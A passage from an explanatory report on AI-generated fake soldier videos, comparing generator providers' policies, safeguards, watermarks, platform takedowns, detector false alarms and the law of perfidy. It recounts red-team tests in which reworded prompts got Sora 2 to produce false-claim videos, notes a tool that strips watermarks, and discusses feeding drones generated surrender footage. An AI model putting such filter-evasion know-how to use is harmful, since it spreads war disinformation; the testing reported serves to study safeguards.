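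Other evidence from the same place can help. When Russian military channels claimed the village of Mohrytsia, in Ukraine's Sumy region, Ukraine's 21st Mechanised Brigade answered with its own video from a street there, according to Командиры Провала's *Могрица против AI-фейка*, an article on a partisan Russian-language site critical of Russian commanders. The video showed that Ukrainian troops could still move on that street. But it also came from one of the armies, so analysts should check it as carefully as the Russian one.

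Satellite images could be faked next. ISW notes that users of an AI tool in Google Earth have apparently generated fake images of military sites despite the terms of use. If such fakes became common, analysts would have to verify the satellite images they now use to verify videos.

### Trump's praying soldiers

Governments also use synthetic footage of soldiers without claiming any victory, as in Trump's November 2026 video of troops praying on a runway. He posted it within hours of a CBS News report that Iran had struck at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites, according to Raw Story, a partisan American site, though the timing may be a coincidence. Two liberal commentators called the post disrespectful and "sickening", and one pointed out that real sailors were facing a deployment that would last past the holidays.

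The prayer video suggests that American troops are devout and united, and a viewer could accept that message while knowing that the soldiers are generated. Unlike the flag at Dobropillia, it makes no claim about who holds a town, so it can't mislead a commander about positions. Fact-checkers at Lead Stories had already identified the clip as AI-generated when it was on TikTok in April, so Trump appears to have reused a video that had been circulating for months.

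## What do generator providers' rules say about members of the armed forces?

Nine companies whose tools generate images, video or talking avatars, among them OpenAI, Google and Midjourney, have no rule about depicting soldiers. Their policies restrict copying a real person without consent and deceiving an audience, and any mentions of armies are mostly about them as customers. These rules protect a famous general reasonably well, but an invented soldier has no likeness to misuse, so little applies to him beyond the rules against deception. A company can rarely tell from a prompt whether the user means to deceive anyone.

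### Consent

Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) has the simplest consent rule, prohibiting any use of another person's image, video or audio without permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require consent only for using a likeness "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so an obvious cartoon of a general would probably be allowed without consent.

HeyGen, which makes talking avatars, and the video generator Pika both ask for explicit consent. HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) extends this to celebrities and public figures, and Pika's *Acceptable use Policy* (2024) to celebrities and politicians. The Pika policy dates from May 2024 and may have changed since.

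Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires less. It bans using personal data without "legally-required consent", and bans impersonating a living or dead person only if the user hides the impersonation in order to deceive. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, is stricter and lists using someone's image without their consent among the violations Google looks for.

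Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) require permission from anyone who appears in a picture that the user edits or animates. For pictures made from a text prompt, its *Community Guidelines* prohibit only images of real people, "famous or otherwise", that could harass, defame or otherwise harm them.

xAI, the maker of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no general consent requirement, but it bans deceptive impersonation of a real person and portraying anyone in a false light. The video company Luma, in Luma AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), bans deepfakes outright.

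The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Synthesia, which sells avatar videos to businesses, bans misleading impersonation only in content from "non-enterprise" plans. Enterprise customers must still respect people's privacy and publicity rights and stay out of disinformation campaigns. Synthesia may trust these customers more because it knows who they are.

### Deception and politics

All nine companies also restrict deception. Midjourney's wording is among the most useful against fake soldiers, because it prohibits intentionally misleading recipients about what an image is or where it came from. Luma prohibits passing off generated output as human-made. SpaceXSI bans fabricating identities, credentials or evidence, which would closely fit a faked flag-raising. Google prohibits claiming that a human alone created the content, but that rule doesn't cover a user who posts a generated image or video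 of a soldier without comment. Google would have to rely on its vaguer ban on "other deceptive actions" in that case.

The political rules mostly concern elections. OpenAI bans campaigning, election interference and "demobilization activities", which in that list almost certainly means discouraging people from voting rather than anything military. HeyGen goes much further and prohibits content that displays political opinions or relates to political matters. This rule would cover a soldier complaining about his president, and it is probably the most serious obstacle in any of these policies to making the Ukrainian and Polish clips.

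| Provider and date | Consent for real people | Public figures | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | If the result could seem authentic | No clause in the general rules | Ban |
| Google, December 2024 | Where the law requires it | No clause | Ban on undisclosed, deceptive impersonation |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No general rule; ban on false light | No clause | Ban if deceptive |
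| Midjourney, May 2026 | For edited or animated pictures | No offensive or inflammatory images | No separate clause |
| Runway, March 2026 | Always | No clause | Ban, including entities |
| Luma AI, May 2026 | For uploaded material | No clause | Ban, including entities |
| Pika, May 2024 | Explicit | Celebrities and politicians named | Ban if meant to deceive |
| HeyGen, July 2024 | Explicit | Voices also need HeyGen's approval | Ban if deceptive |
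| Synthesia, undated | Through privacy and publicity rights | Parody with custom avatars | Ban, including entities, on non-enterprise plans |

| Provider | Deceptive or political content | Uniforms and insignia | War and violence | Military customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deceit, campaigning, election interference | No clause | Violence, terrorism, weapons use | Only after review and approval |
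| Google | Deception, misleading claims about government processes | No clause | Violence and incitement | No clause |
| SpaceXSI | Misleading others, fabricated evidence | Forged credentials only | Promoting critical harm to life | No clause |
| Midjourney | Disinformation, campaign images | No clause | Images of shooting or bombing someone | No clause |
| Runway | Deliberately misleading others | No clause | Graphic violence, incitement | No clause |
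| Luma AI | Misinformation, political manipulation | No clause | Promoting or inciting violence | Licence terms for US government users |
| Pika | Disinformation, campaigning | No clause | Describing or encouraging violent acts | No clause |
| HeyGen | Disinformation, political matters | Deceptive insignia on avatars | Promoting violence, "coordinating warfare" | No clause |
| Synthesia | Propaganda, disinformation | No clause | Uses that could kill, including through warfare | No clause |

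The comparison leaves out Chinese companies' terms for their own apps, but some users reach Chinese models through Western companies. Runway has advertised unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, a version of the ByteDance generator that detection software linked to the faked Russian advances. A customer who uses Seedance through Runway has accepted Runway's rules, so the same model can come with different restrictions depending on who sells it.

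### How close HeyGen comes

HeyGen's policy is the only one that mentions insignia. It prohibits avatars that display deceptive imagery, "including through likenesses, symbols, or insignia". This seems to clearly cover a generated man who wears a real brigade's patch and speaks as one of its members. But the same sentence also covers hateful and cruel imagery, so HeyGen may have had swastikas in mind more than unit patches. The clause also applies only to avatars, so it doesn't cover a generated scene of a crowd of soldiers surrendering.

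The phrase "coordinating warfare" appears in a list of content that promotes violence or crime, alongside incitement and the use of ammunition. It might cover a deepfake that orders an attack, but it is unlikely to cover one that shows a conscript weeping and begging to go home.

### Armies as customers

OpenAI requires its own review and approval for any use of its tools for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. The voice company ElevenLabs requires government bodies anywhere in the world, which would include armed forces, to get prior written approval, according to its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October.

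These rules apply regardless of what the video shows. A Russian regiment that used an OpenAI tool to make a video of a soldier raising its flag over a village would break OpenAI's policy, even if the soldier was invented and the flag was the regiment's own. The rules are hard to enforce because users don't have to disclose that they work for a regiment when they open an account.

OpenAI can exempt individual partners from some of its restrictions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that lets the US department use its AI system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law and with established safety and oversight protocols. The law of armed conflict permits some deception of an enemy, so "lawful" might be read to allow some deceptive uses of synthetic media, though the quoted passage doesn't mention synthetic media.

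ElevenLabs also has a programme for public bodies that offers, among other things, better access to "policy-aligned communications from public leaders". If officials start using synthetic voices for genuine announcements, a synthetic voice will no longer prove that an announcement is fake.

OpenAI's revisions over the past year also concentrated on customers. Its *Usage policies* (2025) took effect on 29 October 2025, a week before the fake surrenders at Pokrovsk spread. The November 2026 version adds law enforcement to the uses that need approval and sets out principles for national security work, but leaves the wording of the clauses on likeness, deceit and impersonation unchanged. OpenAI may have responded to the fake soldiers through its filters rather than its rules.

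### Is a general a public figure?

None of these policies defines "public figure". A president clearly qualifies, as did Zaluzhny when he commanded Ukraine's armed forces. A brigade commander is harder to classify. Few people outside the brigade could name him, but a false order would be meant for his own troops.

When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT's 4o model in 2025, it let users depict public figures but allowed those figures to opt out. OpenAI's head of model behaviour defended this in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the blog reservoirsamples. The company did not want to judge who was "important enough" for protection, so it would let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, includes an opt-out form.

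The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of generated depictions of public figures soon after the launch and said politicians had apparently either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. An army would have further reasons to hesitate, because it would have to tell a foreign company which officers it expects an enemy to impersonate, update the list whenever commands change, and do the same for every other generator.

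OpenAI tightened the rules for Sora, its video app, after the actor Bryan Cranston and the families of several dead public figures objected to deepfakes, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). By March 2026 the app was meant to block public figures unless they had registered their own likeness, which let them control its use, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI closed Sora a month later. Blocking by default suits generals better than an opt-out because they don't have to do anything, but it works only if the system recognises them.

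Voice companies' rules on impersonation have usually focused on politicians. In January 2024 ElevenLabs allowed clones of public figures' voices if listeners would clearly take them for parody, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). After someone used its tool for a robocall in President Biden's voice, the company banned the account and changed its policy on public figures, as GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking* reported. Music software company LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* bans impersonating candidates and elected officials. A general is neither, so he would have to rely on LANDR's ordinary rules about consent and deception.

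Fame also helps protect people's likenesses after death. OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). The family of a private killed in action has no estate with lawyers and would find it much harder to get a company's attention. Google's ban on deceptive impersonation does cover the dead, and HeyGen requires documented authorisation before anyone clones a dead person's voice.

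### Four soldiers, the same rules

Nearly every policy prohibits using these tools to make a deepfake of a famous general calling for a coup, because he hasn't consented, the video impersonates him, and it deceives people about an urgent matter. A moderator who sees it will probably recognise him. The main exception is humour. Synthesia allows respectful satire of famous people with custom avatars, although the same help page prohibits using any avatar to impersonate a private or public individual. If the maker called the coup video satire, a moderator would have to decide which rule applies.

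Providers' written rules give an unknown sergeant nearly the same rights as a general. Runway's rule covers any person, and Midjourney's expressly includes people who aren't famous. But the sergeant's face won't be on any list of public figures, and the company has to take the user's word that he agreed. Sora users who uploaded a picture of a real person only had to attest that they had consent. Other companies leave it to the sergeant to find the video and complain. HeyGen takes complaints by email, and ElevenLabs has a form for people whose voices were used without permission. A prisoner of war can't fill in a form, and a soldier at the front might not see the video until it has already deceived people.

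Requiring consent also protects only the sergeant. If he took money to read a false confession about his unit, his consent would not reduce the damage to the unit.

Putting a civilian's face on a soldier's body breaks the consent rules just as clearly. Aleksei Gubanov, the streamer whose face appeared on weeping Ukrainian conscripts, had not consented. SpaceXSI's ban on false light fits his case best, because the video made a Russian critic of Putin look like a frightened Ukrainian soldier. Under these rules, Gubanov is the only victim. If a hired actor had agreed to play the conscript, the likeness rule would not have applied, though the video would have insulted the Ukrainian army just as much. Synthesia partly addresses this for its stock avatars, which use real actors' likenesses. Customers need Synthesia's written consent to use one in a news broadcast or in commentary on current events.

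When a soldier is invented, no one can withhold consent or report the misuse of his face, and rules against impersonating "an individual" or "a real person" don't naturally apply. Runway, Luma and Synthesia also ban impersonating an entity, and one could argue that a fake private impersonates the army. But that wording more naturally describes posing as the organisation itself, for instance through a fake official account. Luma also requires users to publicly identify output as AI-generated if it "identifies or resembles a person". This rule might cover every invented soldier if "a person" means any human being, but it covers none if it means some particular person.

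Without a rule specifically about members of the armed forces, the company has to show deception, which often happens after the file has left its service. The person who posted the video of wounded men leaving Pokrovsk had said it was AI-generated, and the depiction of a captured B-2 crew began as a parody. Neither maker had clearly broken a rule against misleading people, and the people who did mislead others may never have had an account with the generator.

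Composite footage raises the same problem, since the inserted soldier usually isn't a specific real person. In pictures of Jessica Foster, who is fictional, walking across a tarmac with Trump, rules on likeness protect only him, even though her uniform is the more deceptive part of the image.

### The case for a rule about soldiers

The main argument for a specific rule is that a video shows a uniform but not what the user intends to do with the video. OpenAI said that Sora's safeguards checked prompts, speech transcripts and several frames of each video. A system like that could look for realistic soldiers from an army now at war who are surrendering, weeping or denouncing their commanders. A moderator could then stop the video or ask for an explanation without guessing what the user would write in the caption.

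Companies already write specific rules when general ones fail to prevent a particular harm. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). SpaceXSI's current policy names "nudifying" real people as a violation. Most of these policies give elections special treatment, presumably because a faked candidate harms voters as well as the candidate. Fake videos of soldiers also harm people who don't appear in them, such as the families who watched clips of weeping Americans during the war with Iran.

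The comparison with Grok is imperfect because those pictures harmed an identifiable person and hardly anyone had a good reason to make them, whereas people have many good reasons to generate pictures of soldiers.

### The case against it

A ban on generating images of military uniforms would most obviously affect film. Directors have long dressed actors as soldiers, and AI lets them show troops without hiring many extras. Midjourney's ban on images of shooting or bombing someone already makes it a poor tool for war films, and a ban on uniforms would rule out even nonviolent scenes with soldiers in uniform. It would also restrict satirists, including those who want to mock a real general.

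Journalists and teachers need some of these images as well. Google allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, and Synthesia permits responsible depictions of historical events. A museum might want to show a trench in 1916, and a family might want to animate a photograph of a grandfather in uniform. In its last months, Sora let users make videos from photographs of relatives.

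Training is another legitimate use. Synthesia exempts clearly labelled role-play if a reasonable viewer would understand that it doesn't describe a real person. A strict ban might have blocked the Homefront Sentinel video, which used computer-generated people to warn military families about AI fraud.

A company would also struggle to define a soldier. The weeping conscript probably wore airsoft gear, and many hunters wear camouflage. The company would have to decide whether to count police, border guards, militias and the armies of governments it dislikes.

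Political fairness is a harder problem. A rule against depicting soldiers weeping or surrendering would restrict anti-war messages but not Trump's praying troops, and governments would welcome it. To be neutral, the rule would also have to cover flattering fakes, and many of the people who make those are patriots who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

OpenAI's head of model behaviour objected more broadly in 2025 that staff at AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create, arguing that broad bans feel safe because nobody counts the jokes, images and ideas that never get made. This argument is persuasive for images in general but weaker for realistic footage of an ongoing war, where a false picture can get people killed and its makers could wait or add a label.

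A narrow rule requiring a label would probably be better than a ban. It would cover realistic footage of people in the current uniform of an army at war, whether they are crying, praying or raising a flag. Film companies and armies could apply for an exemption, much as OpenAI already approves individual partners. But people can remove labels, as they did in Bangladesh by cropping out Gemini logos, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no account that a company could suspend.

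## Do the safeguards stop these videos?

The safeguards stop some of these videos. Filters on video generators block many requests for public figures and graphic violence, but in late 2025 journalists could still get fake news reports and videos of weeping Ukrainian soldiers from OpenAI's Sora 2. TikTok and YouTube took down many of the fake soldiers, often only after reporters asked, and copies stayed up on X and Facebook. Hidden marks in the files help fact-checkers more than ordinary viewers, and automatic detectors raise so many false alarms that platforms can't delete everything they flag.

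### What happens to a request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the risks of the image models the company released in September 2026 and the safeguards around them. In the first check, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy before any image is generated, and refuses it if it breaks the rules. This check should stop a prompt for a named general ordering a mutiny.

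If the request passes, a second model examines everything sent to the image generator, including pictures the user has uploaded. OpenAI analyses the prompt and the uploaded picture together because a portrait of a sergeant may be harmless until the prompt puts him in a prison camp. The second model then checks the finished image and can withhold it from the user, since an innocent-sounding prompt can still produce a picture that breaks the rules.

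OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes similar checks on video frames and speech transcripts. Transcript checks are especially useful against fake commanders, because the frames of a surrender order may show only a man at a lectern. At launch, Sora 2 also restricted uploads of photorealistic images of people, accepted no video uploads, and blocked videos of real people who had not registered their own likeness.

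Those restrictions should have stopped users from putting other people's faces in videos, yet some clips with the Sora logo showed Russian streamers in Ukrainian uniform. Perhaps Sora 2 could generate the streamers' faces without an upload and no filter recognised them, or the makers added the faces later with other software.

Videos of invented soldiers are harder to catch because there is no real person's name to filter for, and a scene such as a man crying in a truck contains no graphic violence to flag. OpenAI concedes in the Sora 2 card that "some deceptive content is highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers" (software that sorts content into permitted and forbidden kinds).

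### What journalists got from Sora 2

Two analysts at NewsGuard tested Sora 2 on 14 October 2025, two weeks after its release. They took the 20 most recent false claims from NewsGuard's database, after excluding six about named officials because Sora was supposed to refuse to depict public figures. They entered each claim as a plain statement, and if Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reported that the tool made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt.

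Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five. It also made a fake news report that Pakistan had sent ten Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran. One of the four claims it refused was that the US National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-leaning protesters. The analysts couldn't tell why Sora refused some claims and accepted others.

The analysts tested only 20 claims and were trying to get fakes, so 80 percent is not the rate at which Sora fulfilled false requests in general. But propagandists would also reword refused prompts, so the test reasonably imitates how they would use Sora.

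Sora blocked prompts that named Zelensky, but on 10 October the analysts used it to generate a video of a man resembling him in military-style clothes. The same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, so OpenAI may have closed the gap.

OpenAI's own results were much better. Its testers ran thousands of prompts meant to break the rules through a version of the model that does not refuse, and the filters blocked 95.52 percent of the videos that OpenAI classed as forbidden political persuasion. Both results can be true because OpenAI counted only videos that broke its policy, while NewsGuard counted videos of false claims. A fake report about fighter jets may not have counted as political persuasion.

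For *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos*, NBC News reporters used OpenAI's Sora to make scenes of Ukrainian soldiers crying, saying that the army had forced them to serve, and surrendering with raised arms in front of white flags. NBC did not report how many prompts this took, so the test shows only that Sora could produce such scenes. The reporters also found a clip with Sora's watermark in which a Ukrainian soldier appears to die from a shot to the head, although OpenAI told them that it did not allow graphic violence.

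A more recent test covers still images. In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, had repeated its spring disinformation tests on six image generators and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. The tests concerned fake election images, but most providers have specific rules about elections and none about depicting soldiers, so there is little reason to expect the filters to do better with soldiers.

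### One failure in 282 prompts

OpenAI tested the whole chain of checks for Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. On political prompts, a violating image got through in 0.35 percent of cases for Sunburst and 0.71 percent for Flare, the two new models, compared with 1.06 percent for the previous model, Images 2.0.

The percentages match one, two and three violating images out of 282 prompts, so Sunburst's apparent two-thirds improvement, from three images to one, could easily be luck. OpenAI compared the models prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results, and found no significant difference in the share of violating images that reached the user.

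The filters blocked only about 9 percent of Sunburst's political prompts. For the remaining 90 percent or so, the system produced an image that OpenAI's automated grading judged acceptable. An image of an invented soldier surrendering could well be judged acceptable too, because the card has categories for politics, violence and extremism but none for the armed forces.

OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people were making more than 3 billion images a week. The 0.35 percent rate can't be used to estimate how many of those are forbidden political images, because it applies only to political prompts written to break the rules. OpenAI warns that its test figures are "not representative" of how often such prompts arise, and most people are presumably asking for something else.

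A proper estimate would need the number of people who try to make such images, which the card does not give. If one request in 100,000 were an attempt, there would be 30,000 attempts a week and roughly 100 successes. If one in 1,000 were, there would be about 10,000 successes. The failure rate is also uncertain, since one failure in 282 would not be surprising even if the true rate were close to 2 percent. The test also does not show what happens when someone keeps trying after a refusal. The figure of 3 billion images predates the new models, because OpenAI announced it on the day it released them.

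The September rates are for a model that already has a successor. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the new model on 4 November and put weekly output at 4 billion images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for it, with its own safety evaluations. Images 2.6 can also make animated GIFs, so OpenAI again offers its users moving pictures. GIFs have no sound, which limits what a fake conscript could do in one, but a fake clip of a column of prisoners would not need sound.

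### Marks that travel with the file

Provenance marking is supposed to tell people where a video came from after it leaves the generator. OpenAI uses C2PA, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator attaches a cryptographically signed record of how the file was made, so that software can detect later tampering. But the record is metadata, stored alongside the picture in the file, and is easy to lose.

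Viewers can see a visible watermark without any software. Sora's watermark moved around the frame, which makes it harder to crop out, but NewsGuard found that a free online tool could remove it in about four minutes, leaving some blurring. NBC saw Sora clips in which somebody had obscured the watermark or put text over it.

SynthID is an invisible watermark embedded in the content itself, and it exposed the fake Delta Force prisoners even in cropped copies. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), it can mark video, audio and text as well as images. OpenAI now adds SynthID to the images it generates, alongside C2PA metadata.

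| Mark | After cropping | After reposting |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Lost if the editing software does not preserve it | Often lost when a platform makes its own copy; a screen recording never has it |
| Visible watermark | Lost if it was in the part cut away | Remains, unless someone has covered or erased it |
| SynthID | Usually survives | Usually survives compression and screenshots, though heavy alteration can weaken it |

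In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) explains that finding no watermark doesn't prove a person made the file, because other companies' generators may leave no mark that the detector can read. Google also bars bulk queries, so a fact-checker can upload a suspicious clip, but a platform can't run every new video through the public tool.

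Visible watermarks are becoming less common on Google's AI content because the company began letting users remove them in August, while keeping the invisible SynthID watermark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). This has little effect on fact-checkers, who can still check for SynthID. But someone scrolling past a video of a weeping soldier loses the one clue they could notice without already suspecting a fake, though some Facebook users believed the Ukrainian clips even with the Sora logo on them.

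OpenAI told NewsGuard that it also had internal search tools that could match a video or its sound to Sora's output "with high accuracy". These tools don't depend on marks, so they could work on a copy that had lost all of them. Fact-checkers had no access to the tools and had to examine visual details such as helmets and hands instead.

### After Sora

OpenAI closed Sora's app and website on 26 April 2026. It scheduled the API, which let other companies build Sora into their own products, to close on 24 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* attributed the closures to a change in business strategy, saying OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding tools and corporate customers. Sora continues as a research project.

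Sora 2's closure removed a very easy way to make fake soldier videos. The free phone app had a million downloads in its first five days. A user needed only to type a short description to get a ten-second video with sound. At least half of the 21 fake Ukrainian soldier videos that NBC reviewed had the app's logo.

Other tools had apparently made the rest of the videos, and those tools remained available. Google's Veo produced one of the fake Polish soldiers, and detection software linked some of the faked Russian flag-raisings of summer 2026 to ByteDance's Seedance. It linked others to Sora, even though the app had closed months earlier. That could be correct, because Sora's API was due to run until late September, but a detection result is weaker evidence of which model made a clip than a watermark is.

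Closing a generator also doesn't remove the videos it has already produced. The weeping 23-year-old from the Pokrovsk videos reappeared on X in August, four months after the app closed.

The shutdown may have made the old clips harder to trace. OpenAI said it would permanently delete user data after the final deadline. If that includes the records of who made each video, the best evidence about the Pokrovsk clips could disappear, unless OpenAI's investigators kept their own copies.

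### What the platforms removed

All 21 videos NBC collected had appeared on TikTok or YouTube Shorts. TikTok had removed every one that NBC could connect to a TikTok username. YouTube took down a channel after NBC flagged it, but left two other videos up with an AI label because they did not break its rules. Reposts stayed up on X and Facebook, and neither company answered NBC's questions.

The platforms responded similarly to fake videos of American soldiers weeping during the Iran war. The accounts Tuquero found became unavailable after she asked the platforms about them. TikTok cited its ban on misleading AI content about matters of public importance, such as an active conflict. Facebook said only that the accounts had violated its policies, and YouTube removed a channel for spam.

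The spam rule is useful because YouTube only has to notice that an account keeps posting the same scene, without proving that anyone meant to deceive. But the rule wouldn't catch a single composite video from a military blogger, or a deepfake of a general posted only once.

TikTok told NBC that, of the violating content it had removed as of June 2025, it took down more than 99 percent before anyone reported it and more than 90 percent before anyone saw it. These figures leave out any violating content that TikTok missed. The weeping conscript's account drew millions of views before TikTok deleted it.

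X has relied more on Community Notes from its users, but most copies of the conscript video that Maldita.es examined had none. Removing a video from TikTok doesn't remove it from X, so each company has to find the copies on its own platform unless someone shares a digital fingerprint of the video that the others can search for.

### Why false alarms outnumber hits

If a platform scanned every upload and deleted the videos it flagged as fake soldiers, it would delete more genuine videos than fakes, even with a small error rate on genuine videos, because the fakes are rare among the enormous number of videos people post.

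Suppose a platform receives a million videos, 1,000 of which show fake soldiers, and its detector performs as well as Sora 2's output filter did on political videos in OpenAI's test. That filter caught 95.52 percent of the forbidden videos and wrongly blocked 1.33 percent of the harmless ones. The platform's detector would catch about 955 of the 1,000 fakes, but it would also flag about 13,290 of the 999,000 other videos. Only about one in 15 flagged videos would show a fake soldier.

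If the platform deleted everything on that list, it would take down about 14 genuine videos for every fake. Moderators checking the list would spend most of their time on genuine videos. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 1,330 genuine videos, more than the 955 fakes.

The same detector is much more useful to a fact-checker. If 100 out of 1,000 suspicious clips are fake, it catches about 96 of them and wrongly flags about 12 of the 900 real ones, so nearly nine in ten of its warnings are correct. Detectors work best when somebody has a reason to doubt the clip, such as a strange helmet or an account full of videos of crying men.

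These figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on a platform. OpenAI tested a filter on videos straight from its own model, whereas platforms receive compressed copies from many generators. Gazis and colleagues note that compression and re-encoding change the signals detectors look for, and that making detectors work across different generators remains the field's central unsolved problem.

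Chatbots did far worse in a NewsGuard test with 20 videos made in Sora. According to The Decoder, Grok failed to identify 95 percent of the videos as AI-generated. ChatGPT, which came from the same company as Sora, missed 92.5 percent, and Gemini missed 78 percent. A soldier's relative who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real could therefore be told that a fake is real.

Watermark detectors can raise false alarms too. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said they weren't. Some of the politicians may not have known that staff had retouched a picture, but Google updated the tool after the investigation, which suggests it accepted there was a problem.

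Gazis and colleagues warn that missing a fake or flagging a genuine video as fake could affect armed forces' operational decisions. They recommend using detectors alongside forensic review, provenance checks and verification through the chain of command.

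## When is it illegal to fake a soldier or a commander?

In war it is usually legal to fake an enemy commander, because the law of armed conflict allows armies to deceive each other. It forbids a fake mainly when the fake exploits a protection the law gives, such as the safety of people who surrender, or when it harms prisoners or civilians. That law applies to armies and those who act for them. The anonymous accounts that post fake weeping soldiers for clicks are subject only to domestic law, which varies widely between countries.

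### What Article 37 forbids

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of a legal guide hosted by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, sets out four conditions:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of armed conflict specifically provides.
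2. It leads the enemy to believe that he is entitled to that protection, or must grant it to someone else.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
4. An enemy dies or suffers injury as a result or, on the wider reading, falls into captivity.

The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, does not count capturing an enemy by such a trick as perfidy, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect the victims of war, does. A trick that destroys only vehicles or buildings is not perfidy on either view.

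The same article permits ruses of war and names misinformation as an example, provided the ruse breaks no other rule of armed conflict. Military manuals have interpreted this broadly. Germany's 1992 manual, quoted in Eifuku's *Disinformation and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), allows an army to spread false information to weaken the enemy's will to resist and to encourage defection. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding guide to cyber operations by international legal experts, includes "bogus orders purporting to have been issued by the enemy commander" among its examples of lawful ruses, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The new era of disinformation wars*.

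### A false order to lay down arms

Faking a video of the enemy's top general ordering his troops to retreat from a city is most likely lawful, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The law of war does not protect soldiers' trust in their general's authority. The retreating soldiers are still combatants, so they remain a lawful target for artillery on the road.

A fake order to lay down arms is a harder case, because soldiers who surrender expect the enemy to hold fire, and the law entitles them to that. If the enemy takes them prisoner and treats them properly, it has lied about their orders but has not betrayed the protection they relied on. If it shoots them, it breaks the law whatever made them surrender, since the Protocol forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The fake might also be perfidy if the enemy planned the shooting from the start. *Deepfakes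 and the changing face of war*, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, says that a fake surrender order leading to an ambush would "clearly" be perfidy. That is right if the victims were surrendering when they came under fire, but less clear if they had only left their positions.

On this reasoning the 2022 video of Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender was probably a lawful ruse, even if the Russian state made it.

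A deepfake of an enemy general may still be illegal, because the Protocol also forbids using the enemy's flags, insignia or uniforms to help or hinder military operations, and the general normally appears in uniform. CCDCOE's *Scenario 15* examines a related trick, in which hackers swap the two armies' symbols on a tracking system. It reports that experts disagree about whether the rule covers only physical objects, such as a real flag or jacket, or also symbols on a screen. If it covers both, a false order by text message could be lawful while the same order from a deepfaked general in uniform would not be. No court seems to have ruled on this, and a distinction based on what the general is wearing would be hard to defend.

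### A false surrender

Pretending to surrender and then attacking is a textbook example of perfidy. *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), a post by Eric Jensen and Summer Crockett for West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a hypothetical version using synthetic media. A commander defending a city receives a video in which his own chief of defence announces that the enemy has agreed to surrender and tells him to stand down. He tries to confirm this with headquarters but can't get through. The enemy, who made the video, approaches the city unopposed and opens fire.

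Jensen and Crockett call this perfidy because the attack succeeds only if the defenders obey the law. The video also contains a false order from a commander, but the defenders hold their fire because they think they owe protection to people who are surrendering. Civilians in the story come out of their shelters to celebrate, so the attackers may also have broken their duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

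The ban on perfidy protects future soldiers as well as the victims. Troops who have seen a false surrender are more likely to shoot at a real one. Similarly, a deepfake of a Red Cross official makes troops less likely to trust real officials. In another of Völkerrechtsblog's examples, a state uses such a deepfake to invite the enemy to peace talks and plans to attack the delegation on its way there, which is perfidy. Misusing the red cross emblem or a white flag is illegal even if nobody gets hurt.

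Lawyers disagree about whether a fake that deceives only software can count as perfidy. For example, a drone might hold fire when its camera recognises raised hands, and an enemy could try to feed it generated footage of a surrender. Some experts cited by CCDCOE think perfidy requires deceiving a human. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei disagree in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They argue that if deceiving a machine were allowed, the armies whose systems complied most closely with the law would be the easiest to ambush. Their argument is persuasive, but it is a proposed reading of the Protocol, and states have not yet said whether they agree.

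### Prisoners, real and invented

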